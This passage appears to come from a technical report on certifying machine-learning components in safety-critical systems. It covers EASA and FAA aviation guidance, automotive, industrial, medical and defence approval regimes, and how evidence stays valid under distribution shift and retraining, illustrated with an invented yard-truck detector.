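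A flight processor may store each of a model's weights with 8 bits instead of 32, which requires rounding them. Suppose the original model misses 300 of 10,000 test signs and the converted one misses 305. The converted model might miss 40 signs that the original found and find 35 that the original missed. Engineers should therefore compare the two versions image by image, as well as by their totals. If most of the 40 signs were in dim light, the rounding may have removed faint contrasts that the original model used.

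Engineers and investigators need to know how the model produced a result, and an investigator can spend weeks on the recorded data. Pilots need an explanation they can use at once. For example, a pilot has only seconds to understand a runway-overrun alert. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects the applicant to add other safety measures. The system must also record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

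The number and strictness of the objectives depend on how severe a failure would be and on how much the system leaves to people. EASA classifies the human role into four AI levels, which are separate from assurance levels A to E.

| AI level | Human role |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system processes information without any direct link to a decision |
| 1 | The system assists a person |
| 2 | The system acts automatically while a person oversees it |
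| 3 | The system acts with little or no human intervention in real time |

By these definitions, the yard truck would be Level 2 if a supervisor can stop it and Level 3 otherwise. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal situations.

EASA will at first refuse learned components at assurance levels A and B. This would probably exclude the truck's detector if aviation rules applied to it, because a person it fails to detect could die. Analysts might assign the detector a lower level because the scanner also protects people, but they would have to show that the two sensors are independent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is one part of a larger system.

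### From guidance to rules

EASA publishes its objectives in a series of concept papers, which are not law. EASA describes Issue 02, published in March 2024, as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and says following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can make the objectives binding on a particular applicant.

EASA issued the special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) after receiving a proposal to put a neural network in an aircraft system. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design that the existing specifications don't cover, and EASA had found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethical assessment. The condition is in effect one sentence, which requires the applicant to comply with every applicable objective in the main chapter of the first concept paper and to plan the development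 accordingly.

EASA began to turn this guidance into general rules on 10 November 2025 with a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (training on unlabelled data) at AI Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped write it.

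The first proposal is a generic framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each part of aviation. This is a large task, because the terms of reference list regulations on flight crews, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone airspace, as well as all the related certification specifications. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

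EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and completes the series planned in the agency's current roadmap. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic, so engineers can read much of its design.

Reinforcement learning fits the existing objectives less well because the system learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. With no labels to check, an applicant would have to show that the reward encourages the right behaviour and that the simulator used for training is accurate enough. At Level 3, the person may be remote or absent, so the applicant can't rely on a pilot to notice a bad output.

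### The draft standard: ED-324 / ARP6983

Regulators usually state what an applicant must achieve and accept an industry standard as one way of achieving it. For ordinary aviation software, both EASA and the FAA accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE wants regulators to accept ED-324 / ARP6983 in the same way for machine learning.

In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE introduce the machine-learning constituent, which they define as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Engineers assure the constituent as a single unit. For the yard truck, it would include the code that resizes each camera image, the network, and the code that merges overlapping detections. If engineers assured only the network, they could miss an error in the resizing code that makes the network fail.

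A constituent can contain several pieces of hardware and software, or it can be one part of a larger piece of software. If the truck's detector ran on its own processor with its own image-handling code, the constituent would contain several items. If the developers compiled everything into the main driving program, the constituent would be part of that program. Either way, the existing system, software and hardware standards still apply around the constituent.

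Draft 7, which the committee presented in August 2025, covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It allows only supervised models that do not adapt during use, at assurance level C or below or the equivalent for air traffic systems. Engineers still do the usual hazard assessment first, and they can't use the standard if the assessment gives a higher level. The first issue of the standard also leaves out information security and human factors. NPA 2025-07 covers unsupervised learning, so EASA's rules could allow it before the industry has a standard for it.

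In the committee's view, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that makes errors can still be correct in this sense if its error rate stays within the limit set by its requirement. The argument then depends on whether that limit is right, which the committee leaves to the safety assessment of the whole system.

SAE's first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The standard missed its June 2026 target, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the use cases and a report on reinforcement learning have a target date of 30 June 2027, so early applicants may have to use the standard for six months without its official examples.

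The delay matters to EASA. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency was concerned that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA met with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses the roadmap to tell applicants to follow existing safety processes unless those are clearly inadequate. The agency favours starting with low-criticality functions, and considers experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights good places to gain experience. It also warns against personifying AI, because designers and developers must remain accountable for what their systems do.

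When a design raises a question that the rules do not answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. The paper records the problem and the method the applicant will use to show compliance. It applies to one project or a defined set of products, so other developers can't assume the FAA will accept the same evidence from them.

The FAA has also presented six properties of a trained model to industry. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and then show that the deployed system meets them. The table's figures for the yard truck are invented and come from the earlier examples.

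| Property | Meaning | Yard truck's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement between the model's outputs and the expected outputs in the data | Reported distances are within 1 metre of the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What it reports in rain, and what it reports in snow |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | Misses 0.093% of people, weighted by condition |
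| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.157% of people standing or walking by day |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when the input changes slightly | Change in reported distance when testers add sensor noise |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid input values | Three of four conditions have enough encounters |

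"Precision" here does not have its usual machine-learning meaning, the share of detections that are correct. The definition of unintended behaviour is narrow. If the truck's detector relied on orange vests and missed people without them, most engineers would call that unintended. The FAA's scheme would treat it as expected error because those people are inside the domain, and testing would reveal it only if the test data included enough people without vests.

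Data completeness depends heavily on the type of input. If a model has five numerical inputs, such as weight and air temperature, and engineers divide each into ten bands, they can check all 100,000 combinations. No developer can cover every valid camera image this way, so completeness for a vision system depends on which conditions someone chooses.

### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented use of the FAA's approach is Recommended Cruise Level, a small aid for pilots from Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. An existing algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The function has assurance level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety.

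Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company and the FAA deliberately chose a low-risk function. They could then concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much danger. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, including how Collins collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, tools and settings
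- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q. The paper covers several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax the assurance requirements.

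The FAA accepted a way of showing compliance. Its agreement does not establish how well the network performs in service or give other learned components a route to approval.

The network also replaces an existing algorithm, which engineers can run to find the right answer for any input. Most learned components lack this advantage. It lets engineers produce as many training and test examples as they have time to compute, without human labellers. If they compared the network with the algorithm on three million randomly chosen flights and found no unacceptable difference, they could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in a million would produce such a difference. The claim would hold only if the chosen flights matched those in service. Developers of a runway detector have no algorithm that gives the right answer for every image, so they can learn from the Collins case how to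 work with the FAA, but they would need another way to produce their evidence.

### Waiting for EASA's first approval

EASA's first approval has taken longer than expected. EASA's AI programme manager said that its framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of the year. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first applications over the following 12 months would likely be runway-overrun alerting, then traffic detection.

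It is not clear whether EASA has approved either. Its September 2026 conference paper lists its recent work on AI in aviation and mentions no approved system, although the paper may have left one out. The candidates would be a harder test of learning assurance than the Collins adviser, particularly traffic detection if it relies on cameras, because no existing algorithm could supply the right answers.

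### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA's main concern about ED-324 / ARP6983 is that it focuses on how developers build the model instead of on the model used in flight. The committee members reply, in effect, that their draft covers both. They describe the approach as performance-based, but also rely on a controlled process to limit development errors and unintended behaviour.

Good evidence supports the FAA's concern. Cheng and colleagues trained neural networks for motorway driving on the same data, yet the largest dangerous sideways speed the networks could suggest varied about fourfold. A perfect record of the data and training would not have shown which of those networks was safe. Reviewers can trace a requirement into hand-written code, so a careful process gives them some knowledge of the product, but they have to measure how a trained neural network behaves.

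The argument for the process is based on what tests can't measure. The table lists the failure limits that aviation authorities commonly use for large aeroplanes, and the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence that each limit is met, estimated with the zero-failure rule.

| Severity of the failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
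| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

At level D, testers can measure the finished system directly. At level C, they may need a validated simulator or a design that tolerates many errors, such as the taxiing aircraft's, which combines 12 images. At levels A and B, direct measurement is not feasible, and authorities have traditionally relied on the development process instead. But nobody has shown how much a good learning process reduces a neural network's failure rate, so extending ED-324 to those levels would need more than stricter versions of the same objectives.

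For levels C and D, the FAA has the stronger argument, and certification should depend mainly on the measured properties of the finished model. Process evidence is still necessary because labelling errors and data leakage can make those measurements look too good. An authority can find such faults only by examining how the developer collected, labelled and separated the data.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify these systems with confidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in the same month that leaders of the two agencies would regularly review certification routes and flight-deck automation. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to go further by running joint pilot projects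 and accepting each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. They warn that duplicated work could otherwise make learned components too expensive to certify.

Until EASA and the FAA agree, a developer that needs approval from both can plan one set of tests. Measurements of precision and expected error on independent data would also support EASA's objectives LM-02 and LM-05, and checks of data completeness would support DM-07 and DM-08. The developer would still have to keep the full training history for EASA and negotiate an issue paper with the FAA. It should do both before collecting most of its data, because neither authority can accept evidence about conditions that the developer never recorded.

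## Approval in road vehicles, industry, medicine and defence

An aircraft maker must satisfy an authority before a new design enters service, while a car maker in the United States certifies its own vehicles and the government steps in afterwards if they prove dangerous. Industry, medicine and defence have other arrangements. In each sector, a developer needs to know who decides, whether they decide before or after sale, what evidence they want, and who may accept the remaining risk.

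### Three standards for one car

Car makers divide the safety work among three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning. In a hypothetical example, a yard truck's detector could miss a person for reasons that fall under each of them.

| Why the truck misses a person | Standard | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A loose cable freezes the camera image | ISO 26262 | Detect the frozen image and brake |
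| Low sun hides the person, although every part works | ISO 21448 | Add a sensor or lower the speed |
| The training data show nobody crouching in the dark | ISO/PAS 8800 | Collect the missing data, retrain and test again |

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard from A to D (the strictest) by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, the grade is B if almost any driver could avoid the harm and D if few could. Removing the driver therefore tends to raise the grade.

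Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can test the known hazardous scenarios, but they have to search for the unknown ones. The scenario of a mechanic crouching beside a trailer went from unknown to known when the scanner stopped the truck and an engineer examined the recording.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring of a machine-learning component. Werling and colleagues found that it assumes someone has already worked out how well the component must perform.

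The boundaries between the standards are unclear. For example, a wrong training label is a human error, like a programming mistake, but it causes poor perception in a car with no broken parts. Engineers have to decide which standard to handle such a case under and make sure each team doesn't assume another is dealing with it. The three standards are voluntary, so following them doesn't by itself give a manufacturer permission to sell a car.

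### The UN regulation on automated driving

The first UN regulation covering automated driving systems in general is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June 2026, and on 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent it, as draft Regulation No. 185, to the countries that belong to a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it should take effect around the end of January 2027. An official of the drafting group also expected January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. After the June approval, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

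The regulation covers systems that do all the driving within a stated operational design domain. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this includes cars whose driver may look away but must take over when asked. The regulation does not cover ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

The manufacturer must submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, found no numerical performance limits in a parallel draft with the same technical basis. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring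 in use than on pass-or-fail tests.

A vehicle manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or trace one reported hazard through the company's records. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* describes this as scrutiny of a manufacturer's safety processes and culture as well as its vehicles.

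Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that each test method is credible. According to Sidley, authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests if they doubt the results. A June 2026 amendment to the parallel draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Under that rule, the yard truck's developers would have to disclose that nobody had validated their digital twin for heavy trailers on wet ground.

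The European Union already has similar rules for fully automated vehicles, including criteria for judging results from virtual tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU's simulation rules a useful baseline but criticises them as general and qualitative. It adds that current frameworks assess models one at a time, although a driving simulation combines several. A truck model and a camera model could each pass and still produce wrong results together, for instance if the camera model ignored how braking tilts the truck.

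The lack of fixed limits is the main point of dispute. A fixed test would cover few of the situations a car meets, and a manufacturer could tune its system to pass. Without fixed limits, however, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Because countries under the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, one lenient authority could let a weak system into many countries. The drafters are writing guidance to make assessments more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the guidance was still in draft after a spring workshop, with a revised version expected in September.

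### Self-certification in the United States

The UN forum also developed a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. This version has much the same content but no direct legal force. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give notice if it cannot. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. Federal law requires US vehicle standards to be objective, and "competent and careful" is hard to turn into an objective test.

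American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing federal standards, none of which sets a general safety requirement for automated driving. NHTSA can investigate a vehicle after sale and order a recall. Some states add their own checks before use. California, for example, requires a permit to run driverless cars on public roads.

Many federal standards also assume that the car has a driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* reports that the agency examined 81 of them for this problem. NHTSA's changes to the standards on gear selection and brakes were still proposals on 3 July 2026, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). In December 2024, the agency also proposed a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, 2024).

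*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* compares when the two systems gather most of their evidence. Type approval relies mostly on tests and documents from before sale, while self-certification relies mostly on reports from after sale, which the regulator searches for problems. Evidence from real roads is more realistic, but serious harm can take a long time to show up. A fleet that drove a million miles a month and was ten times as deadly as human drivers were in 2013 would have a fatal crash about every nine months, on average. The regulator could not tell from one such crash whether the cars were dangerous or the owner was unlucky.

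### Classing uses of AI in industry

Regulators do not individually approve most industrial control systems. Suppliers and plant operators usually follow IEC 61508, which the National Academies call a "horizontal" standard because it applies to a technology in many industries. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Higher levels call for stricter methods and a more independent assessor. The standard does not suit learned components well, and in its list of software techniques, using AI to correct faults is not recommended at level 2 or above.

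ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) helps engineers decide how far existing methods can cover a particular use. The first of the two questions they answer is what the AI does, which gives a usage level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Yard truck (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety function, and can make decisions automatically | The detector triggers the brakes |
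| A2 | Part of a safety function, but makes no automatic decisions | A model estimates brake wear for a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions automatically | A tool writes braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A route planner sends the truck past more people |
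| D | Outside the safety function, and kept separate so that it can't affect it | A program schedules trailer cleaning |

The second question is how well engineers can assure the technology, which gives one of three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give it the properties it needs.
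- **Class III:** nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

The two-neuron network from the verification example could be Class I, since engineers can check every case. The truck's detector is at best Class II, because its safety argument needs extra evidence about data, statistical performance and monitoring. A large foundation model might be Class III if it controlled the brakes. At usage level D, even a large foundation model would need no functional-safety measures beyond the separation.

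Changing the design can change the usage level. If the scanner alone provided the safety function, the detector would drop from A1 to C. But the scanner would then be allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100,000, instead of 1 in 100 of those the detector misses. The developers would have to prove that the scanner was a thousand times more reliable than it needs to be in the current design.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements that a supplier could claim to meet. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope stays the same, including general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. The series is unfinished. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period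 on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. That draft can still change substantially.

Until then, the plant operator has to judge whether the supplier's evidence is good enough. The operator also accepts the remaining risk as an employer, within the limits of workplace safety law. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation also requires a third party to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this covers the truck's detector, whose behaviour developed during training but stays fixed in use.

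### Clinical evidence in medicine

Medical regulators ask whether a device's output is correct and whether the device helps patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves most devices with learned functions before sale. The usual route, called 510(k), requires the maker to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

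The evidence the FDA expects for medical imaging software depends on how people use its output. For software that moves urgent scans to the front of a queue, the FDA may accept tests on stored scans from several hospitals. If the software marks possible tumours for a radiologist, the maker often also needs a reader study, in which radiologists read the same scans with and without its help. A reader study can show whether doctors trust the marks too much or ignore them.

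Software that makes a diagnosis without a specialist needs stronger evidence. IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease in people with diabetes, was tested in a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites before the FDA authorised it in 2018. The software identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The target for the first figure was 85%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial also tested whether clinic staff could take usable photographs, which a test on stored images could not have done.

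To estimate how many of its referrals will be correct, a clinic needs to know how common the disease is among its patients as well as those two percentages. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would refer 87 of them, along with about 84 healthy patients, so about half the referrals would be correct. The patients used to test the device need to resemble the patients it will be used on, and in draft guidance from January 2025 the FDA asks makers to report results separately for relevant groups of patients.

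Recorded data can't show how a control function's actions would change what happens next, whether the function controls a truck or sets an insulin dose. Each dose affects the patient's next glucose reading, and a recording can't show what that reading would have been after a different dose. Makers therefore test first on simulated patients and then in supervised trials, where they measure outcomes such as the time patients spend at a safe glucose level and the number of dangerous lows. The FDA's rules for automated insulin controllers require data on clinical performance.

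In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The maker must show that the software's output is linked to the medical condition, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it gives useful results in the intended patients. Published studies can support the first point. A closed-loop insulin system falls in the EU's highest risk class, where makers must normally run a clinical investigation. The FDA places some automated insulin controllers in its middle risk class, but still requires clinical data.

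Before a medical device is sold, the FDA or the notified body weighs its benefits against the remaining risk. The doctor and patient then decide whether to accept that risk in a particular case. Manufacturers can agree with the FDA in advance on some later updates to the model.

### How the EU AI Act meets product law

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. For uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

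How the Act affects a product depends on which of its two lists includes the product's safety law. For the first list, which included medical devices when the Act passed in 2024, the Act's duties apply directly. A notified body checks them as part of its normal assessment, so the maker can prepare one set of documents. The second list includes cars and civil aircraft. The Commission must take the Act's technical duties into account when it writes new rules under the car and aviation laws, but those duties do not apply directly. A car maker would therefore meet them through type approval.

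In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list. Supporters can argue that device makers already face a demanding assessment. The drawback is that the new duties would then depend on future medical rules. Either way, makers should plan their data records before 2028, because nobody can reconstruct years later how an annotator labelled an image in 2026.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

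### Testing and risk acceptance in US defence

The Pentagon buys, tests and uses its own weapons, so no outside regulator approves them. Each service has its own developmental and operational testers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational tests of major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. DOT&E can't veto a purchase, but by law a major weapons programme generally can't go beyond low-rate production until it has completed these tests and DOT&E has reported.

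Other officials accept the safety risk. Under the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, the level of risk determines who may do so.

| Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive |
| Serious | The program executive officer |
| Medium or low | The program manager |

If an army depot bought the yard truck and used it for 4,000 hours a year over 20 years, at 10⁻⁷ strikes per hour, the chance that it would ever strike a person would be about 0.8%. On the standard's example scale, a potentially fatal event of that probability is a high risk, which a program manager can't accept. If the rate were ten times lower, the risk would be serious, and the program executive officer could accept it. For autonomous weapons, a separate 2023 directive generally requires approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

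The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined whether the US Air Force could test AI with its traditional process. In that process, a system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing, and testing largely ends once the system has its full capability. The report concluded that this process fails for AI because deployed models will certainly encounter conditions absent from their training data. Testers would have to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting them.

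Finding 3-2 of the report was that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, developing, integrating, testing and sustaining AI. In the few examples the committee knew of, such as the image-analysis project Maven, AI had been added to systems already in use, outside the normal purchasing process. Finding 3-1 concerned equipment, and the committee knew of no off-the-shelf product that met the Air Force's needs. Commercial tools for retraining models are often designed for a fast, constant network connection, which an air base in a war may not have.

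The Pentagon has since issued more guidance. DOT&E published a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and the office responsible for developmental testing published an AI guidebook in February 2025. These documents partly address the complaint about a missing process, but they don't provide the staff, data links or recording equipment that the National Academies also found lacking.

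In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services' own testers remained, but DOT&E had fewer people to question their plans just as programmes began to use the new AI guidance. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid fielding and created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. The law therefore still requires operational testing before full-rate production, but much of the detailed practice for AI rests on policy that officials can waive.

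### The four sectors compared

| Sector | Who decides | When | Main evidence | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles, EU and UN rules | Type-approval authority | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests | The authority when it grants approval; the manufacturer remains responsible |
| Road vehicles, US | Manufacturer; some states require permits | Manufacturer before sale; NHTSA mostly afterwards | Self-certification, then crash and defect reports | Manufacturer, subject to recall |
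| Industry | Supplier and plant operator; a notified body for some EU machines | Before use, with inspections afterwards | Hazard analysis, safety integrity level, independent assessment | Plant operator, within workplace safety law |
| Medicine, US | FDA for most devices with learned functions | Before sale | Comparison with an existing device, reader studies or clinical trials | FDA for the product; doctor and patient for each use |
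| Medicine, EU | Notified body for most diagnostic software | Before sale | Clinical evaluation, with clinical investigations for most of the highest-risk devices | Manufacturer and notified body for the product; doctor and patient for each use |
| Defence, US | Pentagon acquisition officials, informed by testers | Before full-rate production, with some earlier fielding | Developmental and operational tests | Program manager, program executive officer or acquisition executive, depending on the risk |

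## Keeping the evidence valid when the system or its surroundings change

An approval applies to a particular version of a system in particular surroundings, and both can change. A yard may add a night shift while the truck stays the same. After a change like this, engineers can often reuse the old test results by weighting them differently. If the developers retrain the detector and release it again, engineers have to repeat some of the tests. A detector that learned while working could differ from the tested version within a day, and there is no agreed way to keep its evidence valid.

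### When the yard changes and the truck does not

Suppose a later version of the truck's detector misses 4 people in 10,000 by day and 80 in 10,000 at night (invented figures). At approval, 5% of encounters happened at night. The operator then adds a night shift.

| Share of encounters at night | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.0004 + 0.05 × 0.008 | 0.00078 |
| 7.9% | 0.921 × 0.0004 + 0.079 × 0.008 | 0.001 |
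| 30% | 0.70 × 0.0004 + 0.30 × 0.008 | 0.0027 |

The detector now misses people at 2.7 times its limit of 0.001, although nothing in the truck has changed. It would exceed the limit if more than 7.9% of encounters were at night.

The National Academies describe three causes of distribution shift. The training data may cover part of the operating domain poorly, or they may come from a simulator that differs from reality. The third cause, which affects the yard truck, is that situations that were rare in training have become common. The detector is weakest in those situations.

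If the day and night miss rates from the old tests still hold, engineers can weight them by the new shares to predict the new overall rate before the night shift starts. The operator could then install floodlights or lower the speed limit after dark, and the testers would check the effect. The assurance case should state the 7.9% limit as an assumption, so that somebody is responsible for checking it.

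### Drift detectors and their delay

A drift detector compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to put down to chance. One simple method, the cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of night encounters in week t, and k is slightly above the normal number. The alarm sounds when S passes a set limit. A fleet of 100 trucks has about 77 encounters a week, of which about 4 would normally be at night. With k at 5 and a limit of 8, false alarms would be several years apart.

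If night encounters jump to 30%, or 23 a week, S reaches 18 in the first week and the alarm sounds. If they rise only to 7 a week, S grows by about 2 a week and the alarm takes about five weeks to sound, during which the detector is slightly over budget. Doubling the limit would make false alarms much rarer but lengthen that delay to about nine weeks.

Counting the detector's misses is a much slower way to detect the change. Misses across the fleet would rise from about 3 a year to about 11. Suppose engineers investigate whenever they record four or more misses in a quarter. With the original mix of encounters, that would happen by chance about once in 30 years. After the jump to 30%, the engineers would take 11 months on average to reach that threshold.

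Monitoring the night share works quickly because engineers already know that darkness matters and can measure it with a light meter. For conditions that no instrument measures, they can compare the brightness, contrast or network values of recent images with those of the training images. This comparison may trigger an alarm because someone has repainted the trailers, which might not affect the detector. But new uniforms for ten mechanics could make those mechanics hard to detect while barely changing the average image. A drift alarm is a good reason to run more tests, but engineers can't infer the error rate from an alarm or from its absence.

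### When nobody labels the errors

Engineers need the right answers to measure the error rate in use, but often nobody can supply them. The truck records a missed person only if the scanner, a camera review or an accident reveals them.

Suppose staff start wearing winter coats that are dark and reflect little laser light, so both sensors get worse (all figures are invented).

| Per year, for the fleet | Before the coats | After the coats |
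|---|---|---|
| People the detector misses | 10 | 11 |
| Share of those the scanner catches | 99% | 90% |
| Misses in the log | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| People neither sensor reports | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The log looks the same in both years, but the danger has risen elevenfold. The first sign of trouble could be an injury.

In medical screening, labels can be missing more often for patients the software clears than for those it refers. A specialist soon finds out whether a referral was right, but if the software wrongly clears a patient, the disease may not be discovered for months, and perhaps at another hospital. A clinic that checks only its referrals could therefore see stable accuracy while missed cases increase.

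Labels for some components take almost no work to get. The National Academies give the example of software that predicts where cars and pedestrians will go, since their true paths are known within a few seconds. For the truck's detector, the operator has to create labels by reviewing random recordings and regularly staging encounters. If the operator stages 100 night encounters a month, a detector with a 0.8% miss rate would miss about one person a month. The operator would probably notice a rise to 3% within a few months, but might not notice a rise to 1% for years.

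The National Academies found (Finding 3-3) that systems in open worlds need the "outer loop" of data collection and retraining mentioned earlier. For a new kind of vehicle, developers would need verification data as well as training data, and might also have to change how the system plans its path. For instance, if electric scooters appeared in the yard, training the detector to recognise them would not be enough while the driving software was still designed on the assumption that people move at walking speed.

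### Retraining can break what used to work

Retraining can change every weight in a network, whereas changing one function in hand-written software leaves the code of the others alone. A retrained detector may therefore perform better at night but worse by day.

In a regression test, engineers run the old and new versions on the same cases and look for anything the new version does worse. These invented results cover 10,000 encounters in the yard's new mix of day and night.

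| | Old version missed | New version missed | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day (7,000) | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Night (3,000) | 24 | 3 | 22 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 10 | 23 | 6 |

The overall miss rate falls from 0.27% to 0.10%, but the new version misses six people the old one found. Researchers call such cases negative flips.

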